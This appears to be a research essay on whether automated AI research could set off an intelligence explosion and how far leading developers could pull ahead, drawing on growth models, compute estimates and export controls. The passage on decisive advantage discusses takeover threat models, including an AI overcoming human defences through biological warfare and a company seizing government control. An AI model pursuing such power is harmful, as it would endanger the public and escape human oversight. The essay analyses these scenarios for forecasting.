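Real developers share some of their work and keep the rest private. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives a way to calculate what happens in this case. For a single developer, the calculation divides how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research by how much harder that research has become. If this ratio is above 1, each improvement leads to a bigger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. The ratio crosses 1 where r does, because a value of 1 for either means that faster research exactly makes up for the harder problems.

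For several developers, Burtsev uses a grid of such ratios, covering each developer's effect on itself and on each of the others. He shows that progress across the field can feed on itself even when no single developer's own ratio is above 1, because an advance at one company improves the tools at another, whose work then helps the first.

Suppose two identical developers each have a ratio of 0.7 for their own improvements and 0.4 for their rival's. For an advance that both have made, the combined ratio is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so the field accelerates. For the difference between them, the ratio is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so a small lead fades. AI progress could therefore speed up across the industry while the leading developers draw closer together. A gap between two such developers widens only if the ratio for a developer's own improvements exceeds the ratio for its rival's by more than 1.

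The length of a development cycle also limits how fast a gap can widen. In Burtsev's model, if the ratio is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an advantage can't grow by more than half every six months, however much research the developer does in the meantime. The formula with T has no such delay, so it probably overstates how fast the gap would widen in the final months. If both developers have the same delay, the follower still repeats the leader's path L months later, so the time lead stays constant.

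### Objections, and what the equation leaves out

One commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested that leaks and spying depend mostly on social processes, which may not speed up much when research does. More ideas would then accumulate inside the leading project before any leaked. Kokotajlo agreed that this made a decisive lead more likely than in past accelerations, but he didn't know whether it would offset the shrinking of the time lead.

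This objection weakens the nine-day figure, which assumes that shared ideas reach everyone instantly. If the follower takes a month to learn of each advance and put it to use, it will stay about a month behind even when it has access to everything. At 150 points a year, a one-month lag is a gap of 12.5 points. Sharing keeps the capability gap small only if ideas also spread faster as research speeds up. That could happen if the follower has capable AI of its own to work out what the leader did.

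Another commenter asked what happens if ideas get harder to find. The equation already accounts for this if it happens evenly, because greater difficulty lowers r. But the commenter thought each capability has its own stock of easy ideas, so progress comes in bursts, at different times for different developers. One company might then have an overwhelming advantage in a single area (a "tall" advantage) without the "broad" advantage across many areas that a single index measures. Two companies could also each be months ahead of the other in different areas.

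The leader might also be unable to afford the secrecy that the argument requires. Kokotajlo lists this as something that could shorten a lead, since a company that doesn't sell its innovations gives up revenue and may lose to competitors that do. In 2019 he thought investors or a parent company could support a project for about five years, and noted that DeepMind had never made a profit. Frontier developers now spend far more than DeepMind did then, so five years without sales would be much harder to finance. A few months would be easier to finance, and might be enough if the explosion were fast.

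The equation's most important simplification is to define the time lead, L, only by when each developer reached a given level. This assumes that the follower would have kept the same pace alone, but today's followers don't work alone. Suppose a follower stays three months behind only because a fifth of its progress comes from copying the leader. If the leader prevented the copying, the follower would progress at four-fifths of the leader's pace. The leader would then be 25% faster at every level, and its time lead would grow by three months a year.

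Copying can also shorten the lag if it gets easier as the follower's AI improves, because the follower could skip the leader's failed experiments and reach the same results in less time. A three-month lag today is therefore a poor guide to L until we know how much of the follower's pace comes from its own research.

### How large a gap might be decisive

A commenter asked Kokotajlo whether a decisive advantage depends more on the lead in ideas than on the lead in time. He answered that it might, and called his own model "a bit janky". If the lead is measured in ideas, three years matter in a fast transition only because of the progress made in that time. His estimate of 0.3 to 3 years then becomes a capability gap equal to about 30 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. A project never builds up such a gap if its rivals share all its advances, however fast the field moves.

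The 30-year figure comes from comparisons between great powers, and an AI company starts out much smaller than one. According to Kokotajlo's review, Christiano accepted that a major nation could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a corporation could. Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company gaining control of the US government from inside, by lobbying with far better technology, rather than fighting it.

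Forethought finds that a country or trading bloc would need to start with more than half of world output to dominate by economic growth alone, because otherwise other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. It would also have to stop its technology from spreading, which Forethought thinks would take a large and well-coordinated effort.

Other routes might need much less. Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that attack may be easier than defence, so a fairly small edge in one crucial ability could be enough. His example is an AI good enough at biological warfare to overcome human defences, and moderately good at logistics and production, so it can rebuild afterwards. Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an area where a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

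No particular gap in ECI points would be decisive in all these cases. A 38-point gap might not give a company control of factories or territory, but a nine-point gap might be decisive if it separated AIs that usually fail to break into a rival's systems from AIs that usually succeed, as nine points did for solving problems on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

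## Whether automated research would accelerate, and for how long

Gaps that wide could open only if the feedback loop between AI systems and AI research made progress much faster and kept it fast for months.

Chan and colleagues estimate that the loop would start with millions of automated researchers. They base this figure on OpenAI's chips, which they estimate could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, if OpenAI used all of its capacity for research and none for customers, it could match the daily work of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction.

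### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues describe the balance between a growing workforce and scarcer ideas with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

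While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Putting that into the equation gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r, defined as λ/β, is above 1. (The r in Ord's equation is 1 + λ − β.)

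The step from A to E is less certain when better software makes each AI system more capable instead of cheaper to run, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, but they call this assumption "potentially questionable".

### Where the estimates of r come from

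Researchers have used historical data to estimate r, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared the pace of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers behind it. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made separate estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

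The three central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold. But their 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes fading progress.

The intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because the data are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field. This count misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, and if their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimate of r is wrong.

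A bigger problem is that chips became far more plentiful over the same years. Some software improvements work only at large scale. The transformer, for instance, saves much more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may therefore depend on growing compute, and r would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing.

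Other omissions have the opposite effect. Most estimates leave out the large gains from post-training, the tuning a model receives after its main training run. Counting researchers also undervalues capability if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Economists have tested the equation mostly on fields that grow by a few per cent a year, so it may not hold at much faster rates.

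### How quickly the pace would rise

Ho and Whitfill's estimates, averaged over the three fields, give a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality makes progress 31% faster, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is about the current pace. Nine doublings then take 17 months, which gives their tenfold speed-up in about a year and a half.

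That result depends heavily on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that extra researchers duplicate each other's efforts, which is hard to reconcile with such a high value. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 0.3 for the equivalent number. With 0.3 and the same r, each doubling makes progress only 6% faster, and the tenfold speed-up takes 40 doublings and six years.

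The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast. With an r of 1.4, an explosion could be too fast for any government to keep up, or it could take longer than the time between GPT-3 and today's reasoning models.

The calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in speed when research is automated. If millions of AI systems replaced a few thousand human researchers, progress would presumably speed up at once, whatever happened afterwards.

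### A model with a jump and a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden include that jump. They define full automation as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They then simulate software progress many times, holding the developer's compute fixed and drawing the uncertain inputs at random from ranges.

The first input is the initial speed-up, which they put between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. They base this partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers imply that software progress would become 10 or 28 times as fast, depending on how the question was asked. They also use a simple formula in which having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a combined speed-up of 15. They chose a median below these estimates to be cautious.

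The second input is r, which they put between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They started from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjusted it repeatedly:

| Reason for the adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
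| Researchers no longer get larger machines to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find before automation arrives | 1.2 |

The corrections are much larger than the distance between the final figure and the threshold of 1, so a slightly different guess at any one step would move the median across it. Davidson and Houlden get an r between 1 and 2 when they count only improvements that reduce the compute needed to run AI, which avoids the speculative second step.

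The third important input is the software ceiling, the point at which better algorithms or data could no longer get more out of the same chips. They estimate how far away it is by comparing AI with the human brain. A person's learning up to the age of 30 takes very roughly 10^24 calculations, and they assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a ten-thousandfold improvement. They widen this estimate to a range of a hundredfold to a millionfold.

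The brain also falls short of the limit on efficiency. It receives little data for its size, spends much of its time on irrelevant material, and can change a connection only in response to nearby activity. Davidson and Houlden guess a factor for each weakness and multiply them, which puts the limit another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude above the brain. The multiplication gave up to 14, but they lowered it because they suspected double counting. Adding the gap between current AI and the brain gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate. Nobody has observed efficiency gains close to this size, and Davidson and Houlden call this a "massive remaining uncertainty".

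Davidson and Houlden estimate a 57% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and an 18% chance that at least ten years would. These are years of total progress at recent rates, including the part that came from more chips. Because they attribute half of recent progress to software, three years of total progress takes six years' worth of software improvements.

### What the results depend on

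Doubling the initial speed-up makes everything that follows happen twice as fast, including the slowdown at the end. The effect of r is more complicated, because r falls as software improves. Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling lowers r by the same amount, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress stops accelerating when r drops below 1, which happens long before that:

| r at the start | Length of the second doubling compared with the first | Share of the way to the ceiling before acceleration ends |
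|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer | none |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 17% |
| 2.5 | 12% shorter | 60% |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | 72% |

With r at its median of 1.2, compounding adds little to the initial jump in pace. The pace starts at eight times today's, rises by perhaps another 15 to 30%, and then declines. The model generally produces ten years of progress in one year only if the ceiling is more than ten orders of magnitude away and r stays favourable until software is close to that ceiling.

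The straight-line fall in r is a guess. Returns might stay high until just below the ceiling, which would make the acceleration last much longer, or they might collapse early because the remaining improvements need experiments too large to run.

A second version of the model has AI speed up research gradually over the five years before full automation. It gives a 32% chance of ten years of progress in one year. But Davidson and Houlden also raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the ceiling further away in this version, since the simulation starts from less advanced software. The higher figure therefore isn't purely an effect of gradual automation.

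### The slow company

The initial jump matters so much in this model that it needs better support than a survey of five people. Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, two researchers who forecast AI progress, offer a thought experiment about it. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute:

| Company | Time to work | Staff | Quality of staff |
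|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | nobody above today's median |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | like a frontier developer's |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | all among the world's best |

Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies. SlowCorp has a week to do research, NormalCorp has a year, and AutomatedCorp has AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in a year. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little, even with a year's worth of computing. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less. If going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp makes such a difference, they argue, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should make a similar one. They expect automation to speed up progress at least 10 times, and most likely around 20 times.

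Anyone who doubts that automation would help much therefore has to explain why cutting the number and speed of researchers would hurt so much more than raising them would help. The best explanation is that today's companies have already balanced staff against chips. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the wheat, but a hundred times the usual water on the same land would add hardly any. If research works like this, AutomatedCorp's researchers would have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

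Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the compute available to AI researchers has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and research has gone well throughout, so progress doesn't depend on a narrow balance between researchers and compute. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and run their own AI companies. The aliens could mistakenly argue that their staffing was already about right and that faster researchers would hardly help them.

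The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because compute and staff grew together after 2012, whereas automation would multiply labour without adding chips. Still, the thought experiment shows that the claim that researchers' speed is about to stop mattering needs evidence too. Greenblatt and Lifland also allow for crowding, assuming that going from 4,000 to 200,000 staff helps only about as much as going from 800 to 4,000.

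An experiment could test the argument directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest this but expect it to be expensive. As a cheaper option, they mention asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

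### Tasks that resist automation

The equation treats research as a single activity. In practice, AI will be better at some parts than others, and the slow parts will take up a growing share of the time. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts". For example, if the cost of training a model is split equally between two processes and AI can improve only one, then even making that process free cuts the total cost by half, after which it stops falling.

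Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If the code that runs on the chips already achieves 50% of the hardware's theoretical speed, further work can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and least where it takes many, as in inventing a new model design.

Bottlenecks like these would end an acceleration only if AI stopped taking over new tasks. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a large stock of AI workers confined to some tasks becomes less and less useful, but automating new tasks fast enough can offset this loss. Nobody has data on which research tasks will take longest to automate.

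*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) separates these two kinds of progress. More capable AI can do a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient AI does more work per chip on the tasks it can already do. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion needs both, and a surplus of one can't replace the other. Recent trends suggest that capability is improving fast enough for an explosion, while efficiency is on the borderline. His simulations produce an explosion 49% of the time, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for almost half of the uncertainty in the outcome.

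*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, makes a broader case for bottlenecks. It accepts that models are becoming central to AI development, but predicts more repetition and waste as developers add more agents and compute. In the equation, that would mean a low λ, which would weaken the initial jump and slow any acceleration. Progress could still accelerate if improvements weren't getting harder to find too quickly.

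### Training runs and data

In Davidson and Houlden's model, accounting for the time that training runs take hardly changes the chance of three years' progress in one year. They tested this in a separate version of the model, since a three-month run could seriously obstruct progress that is supposed to double every few weeks. Each time software progress becomes twice as fast in this version, the developer has to halve the length of its training runs, and doing so uses up one doubling of software quality. If the pace would otherwise double after every five doublings of software quality, it therefore takes six.

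That version assumes that a developer can always trade efficiency for shorter runs, which is a stronger assumption for larger speed-ups. At ten times today's pace, a three-month run would have to finish in nine days. If runs can't keep getting shorter, growth could settle at a constant exponential rate, the case that Ord analyses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Developers can avoid some retraining by improving an existing model through post-training, but nobody knows how much.

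Data could limit progress more in some fields than others. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check which ones succeeded. This partly applies to AI research too, since an automated researcher can change a training method and measure the result. Biology depends much more on slow, costly experiments.

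An acceleration might therefore be limited to the skills used in AI research, since the feedback loop needs only those. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms while its usefulness in the wider economy grows at an ordinary pace.

Two of that paper's authors reviewed these frictions in a note published by METR (2026). They thought any one of these frictions might make an acceleration fizzle out, but they didn't find the evidence for any overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

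### Naam's sceptical case

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) argues that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises the reasons: AI can still automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. Naam also saw no sign in September that AI progress was accelerating.

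Cunningham and colleagues, whose model Naam cites, find a much smaller shortfall. They multiply three quantities: how much progress extra research effort brings, how much extra effort a better model is worth, and how much a model improves when its software becomes more efficient. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. With their values for the first and third quantities, this requires a model that scores one point higher on the ECI to make research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared and is rising. On those numbers, the loop needs to be 1.7 times as strong as it is now, rather than five to ten times.

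Even that gap depends on which measurements are used. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for all software improvements together. If the higher figure is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop is already strong enough. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of effort brings less progress, and the threshold rises.

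Naam's point about resources is sound, but the estimates of r already include it, since β measures how much harder progress becomes. After full automation, unlike now, the research workforce would grow along with the software. Present data can't show how strong that feedback loop would be, because AI currently speeds up only some of the work and progress still depends on people doing the rest.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the best case that the remaining tasks will be automated quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that he used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away, but changed his mind after watching AI go from doing arithmetic unreliably in 2023 to solving famous open problems in 2026. Smith quotes him as saying that AI research resembles mathematics because systems can check their answers and practise thousands of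 times.

The comparison works well for making training code faster, but less well for choosing the direction of a research programme, where the result may not be clear for months and a full test can use a large part of a company's compute. METR has also since found an acceleration inside Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI, which counts against Naam's claim that there is none. Naam acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same.

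### What each outcome means for the gaps

Davidson and Houlden's results can be converted into gaps between developers if the time lead stays constant. In 41% of their simulations, the leader at some point makes at least three years of progress in four months. A rival four months behind would then be at least three years of progress behind, or about 45 ECI points at 15 points a year. In 12% of simulations, the rival would be at least ten years of progress behind.

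For a rival a year behind, the chances are 57% and 18%. The companies that trailed OpenAI and Anthropic in late summer 2026 were four to eight months behind, so their chances would fall in between. These figures assume that full automation has arrived, that neither company pauses to check its systems, and that copying doesn't shorten the follower's delay.

The timing of the widest gap depends on how much of the speed-up comes from an initial jump. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, most of it does. A leader three months ahead would gain about two years of software progress, at today's rate, before its rival had automated anything. The gap would then shrink as progress slowed, and once the pace had fallen back to today's, the leader would be no further ahead than before automation. Under Chan and colleagues' assumptions there is no jump, so the gap widens mostly late.

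If the jump is small and r is well below 1, rivals end up closer than they are now. With an initial speed-up of 2 and an r of 0.4, the lowest values that Davidson and Houlden consider, a three-month lead could at most double the capability gap. Software progress would fall below today's pace within about half a year, and the gap would keep narrowing after that.

A narrow acceleration would separate developers in some skills but not others. The leader's AI might be years ahead at improving training algorithms but only months ahead at law or medicine. If growth came in spurts, the gap would open and close repeatedly, because rivals would catch up while the leader was stuck at a bottleneck.

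## Compute as a limit on progress and as a divider between developers

Automated researchers would need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. A shortage of chips could limit how fast any developer makes progress, which would keep the gaps between developers smaller. It could also widen those gaps, because a company with more chips could run more AI researchers and more experiments than its rivals.

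### When extra researchers stop helping

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Roughly half of its compute that year went to research and training, or about 220 chips per person for a staff of 4,000. If the 20 million AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' central estimate shared those research and training chips, there would be 23 researchers per chip.

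Whether that matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Researchers who are short of chips can design each experiment more carefully, drop weak ideas before testing them, or run tests on small models. Labour and compute are substitutes if this always works, but complements, like drivers and lorries, if every good idea eventually needs a test that uses a lot of compute. A haulage company that hires more drivers without buying lorries won't deliver much more.

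Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that keeps its costs down raises its compute per employee by σ%. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At zero, the company needs them in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two into a single quantity of research effort:

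effort = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. Suppose γ is one half, and a company that starts with one unit each of compute and labour gets 100 times as much labour but no more compute. If σ is 2, its research effort rises thirtyfold. If σ is one half, its effort almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

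If σ is above 1, progress accelerates after full automation when r is above 1, as in the simpler growth equation. If σ is below 1, effort is capped, so even with r above 1, progress could keep accelerating only if improvements got easier to find as software got better. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any automation.

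### An estimate from four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per employee. A simple comparison of the two trends gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

But the companies were also training much larger models. If results from small models don't carry over to large ones, experiments have to grow too. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which uses the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest training runs. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing unless the company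 also runs more of these large experiments.

Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, and the two versions differ on why. In the first, companies were switching to the cheaper input, since each calculation cost less than before. But training runs grew so fast that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In the second version, companies were therefore spending more on an input that was getting more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

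The data are weak because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A different ratio wouldn't change σ if it had held steady for the whole decade, but nobody knows whether it did.

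The first estimate is also less robust than the second. It falls to 1.49 on data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just on the complements side, when compute prices are calculated another way. The second stayed near or below zero in every check. Whitfill and Wu also point out that if the first version were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. The evidence therefore leans towards a bottleneck, but confidence should be low because there are only 27 observations, built partly on guesses.

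### Whether experiments have to grow with the models

A developer that could learn everything it needed from experiments a thousandth the size of its largest training run could run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed reduction in experiment size doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. It lets the developer do more research before compute becomes a bottleneck again. To escape the bottleneck, researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments.

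More efficient algorithms wouldn't be enough, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models, and more research could improve their methods. A large automated workforce could do that research.

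Scarce chips could also reduce the value of whatever the researchers discover. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stops growing, better algorithms help only until A reaches T, and after that they add nothing. Today's methods do tend to work best at large scale, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest this may be because developers kept getting more chips and had little reason to look for anything else. A developer with a fixed supply would have a reason to look.

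Some forecasts leave out this bottleneck. The simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* don't model compute for experiments, so the 49% chance of an explosion they estimate is probably too high if σ is low.

### Research labour that chips can buy

As long as people do the research, a developer with few chips can compete by hiring good people. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) credits DeepSeek with several inventive ways of saving compute and suggests that scarcity can encourage bold ideas. A risky new method takes much less compute to try when the training run is small.

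But companies with a lot of compute attract good people too. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. The same essay notes that OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important methods, including reasoning models. It concludes that companies short of compute probably can't make up for it with better ideas.

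If AI research were fully automated, chips would supply the labour, and a small team of brilliant people could no longer make up for a shortage of hardware. A company with plenty of chips and a troubled research department might gain a lot, provided it started with a good enough model. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes Meta in roughly those terms, as spending heavily on AI but constantly changing its leadership.

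### Two developers, one with ten times the compute

Suppose one developer, Large, has ten times as many chips as another, Small. They have equally good models and the same number of human researchers. When AI takes over the research, Small's chips provide a hundred times as much labour as its human staff did, and Large's provide a thousand times as much. The table shows research effort under Whitfill and Wu's formula, with γ at one half and Small's effort before automation set to 1.

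| | Small, before | Large, before | Small, after | Large, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 1 | 4.3 | 30 | 303 |
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 20 |

If labour and compute are substitutes, automation raises both developers' effort enormously, and Large's advantage grows from about four times to ten. If they are complements, Small gains little because it still lacks chips for experiments, while Large gains elevenfold because it previously had more chips than its staff could use well. Large's advantage again reaches ten times, since it now has ten times as much of every input that matters. A compute bottleneck therefore slows both developers but doesn't stop the smaller one from falling further behind.

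With Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.3, which allows for duplicated work, ten times the effort would let Large improve its software only twice as fast as Small, so its time lead would grow by a year every year. The capability gap depends more on σ. If Small's software progress before automation added 7.5 ECI points a year, half the recent pace of the frontier, Large's capability lead would at first grow by about 21 points a year with substitutes and 9 with complements.

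The result changes if useful experiments have to grow with the largest training run. If Large uses its extra chips to train models ten times as big, each of its near-frontier experiments takes ten times as much compute, so both developers can run the same number. With σ close to zero, they improve their software at the same speed, however many AI researchers they have.

Large is still ahead because its models get ten times the training compute. Using Cunningham and colleagues' relationship between compute and ECI scores, its lead is about 15 points, or a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The gap stays at 15 points unless Large's share of the chips grows. But Large could instead keep its models the same size as Small's and run ten times as many experiments, and would then pull ahead in methods.

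### Compute at the top companies

The largest US developers are much closer together than Large and Small. Epoch AI's latest estimates, published in September 2026, are for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
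| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, so the difference equals about three months of growth at that rate. If both companies used the same share of their compute for automated research and λ were 0.3, OpenAI would improve its software 12% faster, which would add only a month and a half to its lead each year. If λ were 1, its lead would grow by five and a half months a year.

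Near-equal compute is therefore a good reason to expect the time lead between the top companies to stay short. It is a much weaker guide to the capability gap, which could still widen if both companies sped up. Companies with similar total compute can also differ in how much they use for research. If Anthropic stopped serving customers and put all its compute into research, while OpenAI continued to use half of its own for research, Anthropic would have 37% more research compute than OpenAI but would give up its revenue.

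A leader could also get more chips quickly, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five companies in the table together probably used less than half. A company could outbid other customers if running its automated researchers on the chips were worth more than anyone else's use of them.

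Something like this is already happening on a small scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in money, which buys compute for the next ones. According to Second Thoughts, xAI couldn't use its Colossus 1 data centre and was handing it to Anthropic. Demand for chips has also been growing faster than supply, which favours companies that signed contracts early. Second Thoughts cites an estimate that OpenAI had contracted twice as much future data centre capacity as Anthropic, so the two may not stay as close in compute as they were at the end of 2025.

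### Chinese developers and export controls

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) were smuggled through 2025. On the central estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's total, and the whole country would have had about 2 million H100-equivalents, not much more than OpenAI alone used.

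Many Chinese companies share those chips, so the differences between individual developers are even larger. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicted in November 2025 that China would be only three to six months behind despite a fivefold US advantage in compute, partly because both countries divide their chips among many developers. At the end of 2025, a single project with all of China's chips would have had about as much compute as OpenAI.

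Chinese developers have also got round export controls by renting chips abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing access.

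Slower releases would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model was as close to the frontier as the last. Kimi K3 was about five months behind when it came out. With a new model every six months, the lag would rise from five months at each release to 11 just before the next, and average eight. With a new model every 12 months, it would average 11. Having fewer chips would probably also weaken each model.

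Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months. That would be within the range of the past two years, when Chinese developers took six to nine months to pass the best US models. The rule is two weeks old and requires licences for rentals rather than banning them, so it is too early to know whether Moonshot will lose access.

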